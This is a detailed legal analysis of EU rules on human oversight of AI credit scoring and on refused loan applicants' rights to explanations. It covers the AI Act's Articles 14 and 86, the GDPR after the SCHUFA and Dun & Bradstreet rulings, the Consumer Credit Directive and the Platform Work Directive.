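Much of the scholarly criticism concerns who is responsible for addressing automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of it, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that tiredness, workload and training also contribute to the bias, and the provider does not fully control any of these. They think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty, although it does not mention the bias.

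Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for an effective overseer in 2024, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over their own actions (they are not exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. The software company can help with power and knowledge, but whether the employee is exhausted or has a reason to care about the applicant depends mostly on the bank.

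Melanie Fink, a law professor whose views appear in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), raises a more basic objection, that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs and are better at listening to the person affected. On that view, the employee might do more good by asking the applicant about their temporary work than by trying to check whether 0.50 is accurate. Fink also warns that officials can be formally responsible for decisions without having the time or understanding to influence them.

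The Act also mentions only the risk of trusting a system too much. Employees who distrust the model too much might approve loans that people cannot repay, or refuse applicants whom it rightly scored highly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human mistakes.

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and no single rule would suit every system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) observe in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that someone who supervises a self-driving vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, whereas a loan reviewer may need training in ethical reasoning. They also acknowledge that testing whether reviewers catch errors takes money and expertise, which small companies may lack. A checklist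 is cheaper, but an organisation could meet every item on it while its reviewers miss most mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

Proportionality is a good reason not to set a fixed number of minutes per file or an error rate for every system, but it doesn't excuse weak oversight of credit scoring. Article 27 requires even private lenders to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although most private companies have no such duty, so legislators evidently considered the risk serious. A proportionate measure for the loan model should therefore be more than a notice about automation bias. At a minimum, the employee needs the relevant facts about the applicant, time to consider them and real freedom to approve the loan.

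## What explanation can an affected person demand under Article 86?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the refused applicant in the loan case a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the bank, covering the scoring model's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The Commission left the right to an explanation out of its original proposal because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce the number of wrong decisions, according to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Even in February 2024, the draft gave people only a right to "request" an explanation. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* compares this to a right to ask Google to pay off one's mortgage, which Google could refuse. The final text gives people a right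 to "obtain" an explanation, so the deployer, such as a bank, must provide it.

### When the right applies

The text of Article 86(1), which the Commission reproduces in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, contains four conditions:

- The deployer has taken a decision about the person. Here, the bank has refused the loan.
- The decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are on that list, but Article 86 excludes them. It also leaves out systems that are high-risk only because of product safety law, so a patient could not use it to ask about a surgical robot.
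- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR uses almost the same words, and its recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- The person considers that this effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant's own view counts, so the bank cannot reject the request merely because it thinks the refusal was fair. The applicant might suspect discrimination, for example.

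Article 86(2) allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to make exceptions to the right to an explanation or restrict it. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

AlgoSoc points to a weakness in the second condition. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for minor roles also takes its system out of Article 86. If the claim is wrong, the applicant may never find out, because the bank has to tell people about the system only if it is classified as high-risk.

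### Decisions that a person signs

The bank cannot avoid Article 86 by having an employee confirm the refusal. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that this rule does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it. Article 86 has no such limit. It also requires the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, which suggests that the system need not have decided alone. AlgoSoc concludes that the right can cover systems whose role ranges from advising on a decision to fully determining it.

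Article 86 is less clear about how much the output must influence the decision. Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article does not use that word. If the employee ignores the 0.50 and refuses the loan because the payslips are forged, the right probably doesn't apply. If the score put the application in the refusal queue and the employee found no reason to take it out, the right should apply. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so "mainly" is a poor basis for excluding ordinary cases of human review. The score's influence is hard to judge in practice because only the bank knows how much it mattered.

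### What the bank must explain

The system's role includes when in the decision process the bank used the model, what the model produced and what the bank did with that output. In the loan case, the applicant should learn that the model scored the application, that the bank set the 0.60 threshold and that an employee could have approved the loan anyway. Radtke's *Right to explanation* sees explaining the system's role as the most distinctive part of Article 86, given how much data protection law already requires. If a decision depended on several AI systems, knowing how they interacted could help someone bring a claim under other laws, such as those on product liability.

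The meaning of "main elements of the decision" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the bank could give only its final ground, such as insufficient creditworthiness. On a broader reading, it must also identify the facts behind that ground. Recital 171 supports the broader reading because, under it, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who knows only that they were not creditworthy enough cannot tell whether the bank had the wrong employment data.

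*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, goes further and argues for a broad meaning of "explanation", because existing methods for generating explanations do not supply the rationale that law calls for. Explaining why a score fell does not explain why the bank was entitled to rely on it. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, mention a finding that owning a dog correlates negatively with creditworthiness. If a model used that correlation, the bank could report it accurately and the applicant still wouldn't know why owning a dog should count against them. Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to justify each factor, but an applicant who learns of a strange one can at least challenge it.

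The Court of Justice has not yet clarified any of this. A district court in Sofia asked it whether Article 86(1) lets a court demand source code and "black box data" from a telecoms company that generates invoices automatically (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). Invoicing is not an obvious Annex III use, so the case may not have been a good test. In December 2025, the Court rejected a second request in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

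Another request from the same Sofia court is pending, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. It concerns an expert who used software to prepare a report for a dispute between two insurers. The court asks, among other things, whether the expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking the software's result against their own professional knowledge. Such a check should not be enough, at least in the loan case, because it may improve the decision but doesn't explain it to the applicant.

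In the meantime, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) suggests using GDPR case law as a guide, since disputes under the GDPR have raised many of the same questions.

### Two answers to the loan applicant

Suppose the employee let the refusal stand because the applicant's temporary contract would soon end. The applicant asks for an explanation. This answer would probably breach Article 86:

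> Thank you for your enquiry. Unfortunately, you do not meet our current lending criteria. We use a modern and secure scoring system, and a member of staff has reviewed the result. We cannot comment further on individual decisions.

This one should comply:

> We used a credit-scoring model to help us decide on your application. It gave you a score of 0.50. A higher score means that the model estimates a higher chance of repayment. We refuse applications below 0.60 unless an employee finds good reason to approve them. The two facts that most influenced your score were your income, which raised it, and your lack of a permanent employment contract, which lowered it. The model is less reliable for people without permanent contracts, so an employee with the power to approve the loan looked at your payslips and current contract. The employee confirmed the refusal because the contract ends in four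 months and your application did not mention any work after that. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, please send us the correct information.

The first letter mentions both the system and the reviewer, but the applicant cannot use it to check anything because it leaves out what the model produced, how the bank used the score and why the employee agreed with it. The second letter lets the applicant respond that their employer has already renewed the contract, or ask why the bank gave so little weight to years of steady temporary work.

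The second letter contains no code or formula. Its last paragraph goes beyond what Article 86 expressly requires, but takes the bank little effort. The third paragraph is the hardest to write honestly, because the employee must have examined those documents and recorded the reason.

### What Article 86 leaves out

Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. A bank that answered after a year would defeat the purpose in recital 171, but the applicant could not point to a specific day on which the answer became late. The article also prescribes no form, so the bank could explain its decision in a letter, in an app or over the phone.

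Article 86 also gives no express right to a new decision. If the explanation shows that the bank misread the contract field, the applicant must rely on other law, or on the bank's goodwill, to have the refusal reconsidered. The right applies only against the deployer, here the bank, so the applicant cannot use it to demand anything from the software company, even if the bank does not understand the score.

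### Whether the right already applies

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* keeps that date as the general start date, and none of its exceptions mentions Article 86. The Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

There are good arguments for reading the text literally. The legislators specified precisely which provisions to delay, and even excluded one paragraph of Section 1, on the Commission's classification guidelines, from the postponement. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, but without either, a bank can still tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Article 86 also identifies the relevant systems by reference to Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone.

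The opposing argument is that nobody can meet the second condition of Article 86(1) until December 2027, because no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" before then. Article 6(2) gives Annex III systems that status, and it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until that date. The exemption for minor roles is in the same section, so if Article 86 already covered the whole list, some systems could fall under it now and drop out when the exemption starts to apply. The bank would also have to give the applicant an explanation more than a year before the software company had to give the bank instructions for use.

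The second reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 depends on a classification that has no legal effect yet. But the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 expressly, and a court could give weight to the fact that they did not.

The Commission does not appear to have published a view. The AI Act Service Desk correctly reproduces Article 86 without marking it as amended, but that does not settle the question. In the pending insurance case, the Sofia court also asked whether the Act can cover legal relationships that began before the Act applied and still have effects. That request dates from 2025, so it does not address a mismatch that arose in July 2026.

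### Systems already in use

The grace period for older systems in Article 111(2) may matter more to most people than this dispute. The amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III". Until an older system's design changes significantly, "this Regulation", including Article 86, does not apply to its operators, who include deployers.

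If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every credit model in use today predates it. The applicant would then have no claim under Article 86 now, even if the article already applies, and might still have none in 2029 if the bank were using the same model.

A weak argument against this result is that the cut-off date is unclear, because different parts of Chapter III start at different times. The section on the bodies that certify high-risk systems, for example, has applied since August 2025. But the cut-off would make little sense if it came before the rules it gives relief from.

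A better argument relies on the purpose of the grace period, which the European Parliament and Council describe mainly in terms of selling and using unchanged products. A bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything, so a court might confine Article 111(2) to duties that concern the product. However, the 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems, in the same paragraph, binds deployers as well as providers, which suggests that the grace period covers deployers' duties too.

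Much would then depend on what counts as a significant change. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by comparison with the provider's initial conformity assessment. A model sold before the rules applied may never have had such an assessment, so it is hard to say whether yearly retraining on new loan records would end the grace period. Replacing the model with a different one should end it.

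### Complaints and fines

If the bank ignores a valid request, the applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle the applicant to a ruling on their own case. It leaves other remedies open, so the applicant may also be able to sue under national law. The Act is also on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, so an organisation could bring one against a bank that routinely refused to explain its decisions.

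Article 99 sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86. Article 99(4) lists the provisions whose infringement can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86, even after the 2026 amendment extended it. Member States must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the bank could be fined in one country and warned in another.

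The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has broader powers over the systems it supervises. Suppose a technology company builds a general-purpose AI model, turns it into a recruitment tool and uses the tool to reject its own job applicants. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can fine that company up to the maximum in Article 99(4) for any infringement, including those Article 99(4) does not list. These powers do not help the loan applicant, because the bank bought its model from an unrelated company.

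### Whether the right is too weak

BEUC, the umbrella group for consumer organisations across Europe, wants guidelines to make the right more useful. In BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks for:

- explanations whenever an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, without the consumer having to ask
- a reasoned refusal, within a short and defined period, if a deployer believes it owes no explanation
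- a two-step process in which people first obtain the explanation and can then complain under Article 85 if it suggests a breach.

The link to complaints follows from recital 171, since someone who knows nothing about a decision can hardly show grounds for a complaint. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or a system that was not properly validated. A bank is unlikely to disclose such breaches voluntarily, and the phrase "main elements of the decision" gives weak grounds for requiring it to. The demand that explanations be given without a request also goes beyond the text, because a right to obtain something normally means the person has to ask for it. Guidelines could recommend both but could not make them binding. The Act's list of guidelines that the Commission must issue does not mention Article 86, and BEUC accepts that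 new legislation may be necessary if guidelines do not work.

Simona Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden, thinks the article has a deeper fault. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation*, she objects that it leaves out the provider, who knows most about how the system works. Her example is ETIAS, the EU's system for pre-travel checks on visitors who do not need a visa. An officer could say that a search led to a refusal and that someone verified the output manually. Demková believes this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would learn nothing about whether the system had profiled them unlawfully. (Article 111(1) gives such large EU databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.)

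She may be too pessimistic about what would satisfy the article, because an answer like that gives the traveller no basis for exercising any right. Her point about the provider is harder to rebut. She proposes reading the Act as a whole, so that a deployer who cannot explain an output must ask the provider about it. For public authorities, she would combine this with their duty to give reasons under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that "explanation cards", which help deployers understand a system under Article 13, could also help the person affected.

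The best argument for the right is that it costs little to use. AlgoSoc notes that people can get information directly from the organisation that made the decision, without starting legal proceedings. It also expects the right to help where algorithms contribute to decisions on welfare benefits but officials make the final choice. The right could similarly help a refused loan applicant who can't afford a lawyer, since a letter identifying an outdated employment record could be enough to correct the mistake.

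## What do data protection, consumer credit and platform work law add?

The applicant in the loan case may not need Article 86 of the AI Act, because the GDPR and the new Consumer Credit Directive already entitle people to explanations of automated credit decisions. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the directive's rules took effect on 20 November 2026. The Platform Work Directive gives similar rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. None of these rights depends on whether a system is high-risk, so the bank cannot avoid them by claiming the AI Act's exemption for systems that play a minor role or its grace period for older systems.

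### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. In the loan case, the controller is the bank, because it decides to run the model on people's applications.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

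Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell people about its processing of their data without waiting for them to ask, whether it collects the data from them or from someone else, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets people ask the bank whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. For automated decisions under Article 22, all three articles also require the bank to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person.

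The bank normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 86 of the AI Act has neither a deadline nor a fine of its own.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but none of these articles contains the word "explanation". Article 22(3) lists the recital's other safeguards but leaves out the explanation. Since recitals cannot create rights by themselves, lawyers disagreed for years over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

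The narrow view, which Radtke summarises, relied on the identical wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR. A bank has to provide the information in Article 13 when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, a refused applicant who asks for the logic would receive the same general description.

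Radtke replies that Article 15 would then add nothing. A person makes an access request about their own case, often after the decision, when the controller can explain it better. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already drawn a similar distinction in a case about the Austrian postal service. It called Article 15 a genuine right of access, unlike Articles 13 and 14, and required more specific information about who had received someone's data.

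### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The word "solely" was another obstacle. Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies and take the final decision themselves, so an agency could argue that it had made no decision. The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with credit scores. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers,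 not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to her, and the lender could not explain it either, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

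The CJEU closed the gap by applying the three conditions of Article 22 to the score itself: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and nobody disputed that it was profiling. The effects were significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

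The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, even though it is worded as a right, so people do not have to object first. The agency must qualify for one of the three exceptions from the start, and it must give people the information required by Articles 13 to 15.

The CJEU's reasoning depends heavily on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes. According to the same source, it is less clear that a score is a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court had to establish whether scores played a determining role in the case, and then whether an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court already had serious doubts about the most likely exception, a German statute that regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

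### What SCHUFA means for the loan

In the loan case, the software company sells a model and the bank calculates the scores itself. The gap that worried the CJEU does not arise, because the bank takes the decision and can ask its supplier how the model works. The bank could therefore argue that the ruling covers only scores that one organisation sends to another, and the Court did tie its conclusion to such circumstances. But the Court interpreted "decision" more generally, and it would be odd for applicants to lose protection because a bank calculated the scores itself. AlgoSoc reads the ruling as opening Article 22 to certain partly automated decisions.

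This disagreement over the scope of SCHUFA matters mainly when an employee opens the file but almost always follows the score. If the employee clicks "confirm" without looking at the file, the refusal is solely automated on either reading. If they reach their own view from the payslips and the contract, the score does not determine the outcome, and Article 22 does not apply.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

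The CJEU settled the dispute over explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet showed that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing, which did not fit the operator's refusal. The agency added nothing after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, considered that it had done enough. CK then challenged the City's decision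 before the Administrative Court in Vienna.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency owed CK much more:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that CK could verify all this.

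The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court arrived at this phrase partly by comparing language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary.

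The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that they must also understand how the controller used that data. This is a fair summary, since a list of data would not describe any procedure.

The right exists mainly because people need it to use Article 22(3). CK could not sensibly express a view on the assessment or contest it without knowing the reasons for it.

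### Why an algorithm is not enough

This purpose also explains why the CJEU thought a formula insufficient. Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. If the bank sent the loan applicant the model's full list of weights, the applicant might still not know that the missing permanent contract had counted against them. The Court also expressly held that a model's complexity does not relieve the controller, here the bank, of the duty to explain.

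The words "actually applied" may be harder to satisfy, because a controller cannot describe a simplified method that it did not use. In CK's case, if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had disclosed to her, the agency had to explain the difference. Likewise, the bank could not tell the applicant that it weighs all circumstances equally if the model gives most weight to income.

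This creates a difficulty for complex models. Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that methods for explaining such models after the fact only approximate how they produce their results, so a right to an explanation is workable only if the model itself is interpretable. The CJEU did not address this argument or ban complex models, but a bank that relies on an inaccurate approximation may not be describing the procedure it applied.

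### Why counterfactuals may be suitable

The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the controller to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank might tell the loan applicant whether the model would have scored them above 0.60 with a permanent contract.

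Such a statement is short, needs no mathematics to understand, and can reveal grounds for a challenge. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved their loan if they had been 50 or younger. The article notes that this could support a discrimination claim, even though the applicant cannot become younger.

However, the Court wrote only that the national court "could" find this sufficient, among other possibilities. Radtke points out that the Court made this remark in a case where a possibly incorrect high score had led to a refusal, though he expects counterfactuals to be useful more widely. A statement about the contract alone would also leave the applicant unaware that the bank used their income, and the ruling requires them to know which data it used. The bank would be safer combining the counterfactual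 with a list of the data and a plain description of how the score affected the decision.

### Trade secrets

Credit agencies often refuse to explain scores because competitors could copy their methods or customers could game them. Recital 63 of the GDPR provides that access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but also that protecting them should not result in withholding all information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. For instance, it might let the applicant learn that contract status lowered the score, but not the exact weight it carried.

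A controller therefore cannot decide for itself that its trade secret outweighs the right of access. National legislators cannot decide this in advance for every case either. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

In the loan case, the secret probably belongs to the software company, while the bank has the duty to explain. The ruling also covers third parties' secrets, but the bank should still settle in its contract what the software company must disclose if an authority or a court asks, because the bank cannot hand over information it does not have.

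### How national courts and authorities apply the right

Metikoš and Ausloos, at the University of Amsterdam, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the disputes by whether they concern when the right to an explanation applies, what an explanation must contain, or how to balance the right against other interests.

In the national stages of the two CJEU cases, authorities and courts reached very different conclusions. Hesse's data protection authority did not consider it established that SCHUFA had broken the law, whereas Austria's ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide more information. An Austrian federal court thought the reference to "equal weighting" insufficient, but the City of Vienna then accepted it.

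CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce the right to an explanation. More than five years after a court had found in her favour, she was still litigating over what the agency had to tell her. Few people would do that over €10 a month, although Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, counts the right among the most important remedies people have for contesting AI.

When the right applies depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Cutter, regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Organisations can find this hard to demonstrate, partly because they often use such systems to save staff time.

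The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions, so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

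The bank would need better evidence than Uber had. It should be able to show that the employee saw the payslips and the contract as well as the score, and was free to approve the loan. A record that an employee opened the file for twenty seconds would support the applicant's case more than the bank's.

This test has the awkward consequence that the GDPR requires a bank to explain less when its human review is better. An applicant whose file the employee examined carefully has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), even though the score may still have influenced the employee. The applicant still has the right to a copy of their data, which should include the 0.50 and the contract status the bank recorded. If the record is wrong, they can have it corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR.

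### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new consumer credit law has no such gap. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It does not include the word "solely", so the loan applicant is covered even if the employee reviewed the file carefully. The processing does not have to involve AI either, so a spreadsheet that calculates a score from someone's income would be enough.

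Article 18(8) gives the applicant a right to human intervention, which has three parts. They can:

- obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- express their own point of view to the lender
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The bank must also tell applicants about this right. When it rejects an application, Article 18(9) requires it to inform the applicant without delay and, where applicable, to say that the assessment was based on automated processing and how to contest the decision.

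Article 18 is stronger than Article 86 of the AI Act because it includes a right to a review, while Article 86 gives no express right to a new decision. An applicant whose employer has renewed their contract can ask the bank to reconsider the refusal because of the renewal. However, Article 18 does not guarantee that the bank will change its decision, and it does not set a number of days for the explanation or the review.

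Article 18 also limits what data the bank may put into the model. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use data from social networks, or sensitive data such as information about health or religion. An explanation that mentioned either kind of prohibited data would reveal a breach.

The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" offers. It excludes mortgages, which have their own directive. It does not affect the GDPR, so an applicant can use both laws at once.

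### Where the consumer credit rules apply

Member States had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply the rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). On 1 October 2026, the Commission formally called on Cyprus and 15 other late Member States to finish doing so, according to a Cyprus News Agency report (Κωστάκη, 2026). Spain was given two months, according to Qué! (2026).

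Austria has transposed the directive through a new consumer credit act. In its press release *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomed the protection against excessive debt but warned of high administrative costs.

These delays matter because a directive does not normally bind a private company until a country transposes it into national law. Where a country has not done so, the loan applicant generally cannot enforce Article 18(8) against a private bank and would have to rely on the GDPR or on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

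### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 shows how specific EU legislators can be about explanations, although it does not help the loan applicant. It applies to platforms that organise people's work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The people who oversee these systems must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act requires similar competence and authority but does not expressly protect reviewers from retaliation. Under Article 10(5) of the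 directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

Article 11 covers explanations and review. Suppose software flags a courier for late deliveries and a manager suspends the courier's account. The platform must:

- give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect
- offer a contact person with whom the courier can discuss the facts and the reasons
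- answer a request for review in writing within two weeks
- correct the decision if it infringed the courier's rights, or offer compensation if correction is impossible.

These rights apply both to decisions a system makes and to decisions it only supports. They give the courier three protections that the AI Act does not give the loan applicant: deadlines, a named person to talk to and a duty on the platform to correct mistakes.

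Most couriers do not yet have these rights in practice. The deadline for transposition was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four Member States missed it. The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About half of the countries without a law at the start of December were debating one, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states had recently had to call on the government to present a draft bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

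### What is left for Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so it may add little to data protection, consumer credit and platform work law.

Radtke thinks Article 86 mainly adds an account of the system's role because, since *Dun & Bradstreet*, Article 15 of the GDPR already requires a broad explanation of how a decision came about. AlgoSoc reached a similar view after the SCHUFA ruling alone. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* goes furthest and considers Article 86 inapplicable to credit scoring because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation.

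*Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, concludes instead that Article 86 gives people complementary protection against the risks of data-driven decisions, even though it resembles Article 22 of the GDPR.

The words "to the extent" suggest that the answer varies with the decision. *Déjà vu?* has the better argument for decisions in which a person plays a real part, because the GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Radtke gives too little weight to this limit in assuming that the GDPR and Article 86 have much the same scope because almost any AI decision about a person involves their personal data. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after seriously considering an AI system's ranking, the GDPR gives the applicant no right to an explanation and no consumer credit law applies, so Article 86 may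 be the only one of these rights available. The same is true when an official refuses someone's benefit claim on a system's advice.

For the loan applicant, the more convincing view is that Article 86 gives way to Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) requires the bank to explain the effects of the automated processing on the decision, which overlaps heavily with the explanation of the system's role that Article 86 requires. Article 86 could still matter for a mortgage, where the directive does not apply. It might also matter where a country has not transposed the directive, because it would be strange if Article 86 gave way to a right that the applicant could not enforce. The CJEU has not ruled on this.

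The bank can answer the applicant without first resolving how these laws overlap. A letter that identifies the data, describes how the model and the employee used them, and invites the applicant to respond and request a review should satisfy all of these laws.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

The contract exception in Article 22 could soon become easier to use. It currently requires an automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract, so an applicant can object that an employee could have decided instead. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would remove this objection by letting a decision count as necessary even if a person could have taken it.

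The proposed GDPR changes are part of the same package as the AI Act amendments but have moved more slowly. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and no final text appears to have followed by early December. If the changes became law as first proposed, banks could refuse more loans without human review, but they would still have to explain automated refusals, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires, and provide human intervention on request.

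The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, have also been working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, but do not appear to have published them yet. Until they do, there is no official guidance on what Article 86(3) leaves for the AI Act to cover.

### The loan applicant's rights under each law

The table assumes a consumer loan of less than €100,000.

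| Law | What the applicant can demand | When the right applies | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | General information about the automated decision-making and its logic, without having to ask | If the refusal is solely automated, or possibly if the employee draws strongly on the score | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1) and (3) | A copy of their data, including the score of 0.50 | Always | In force |
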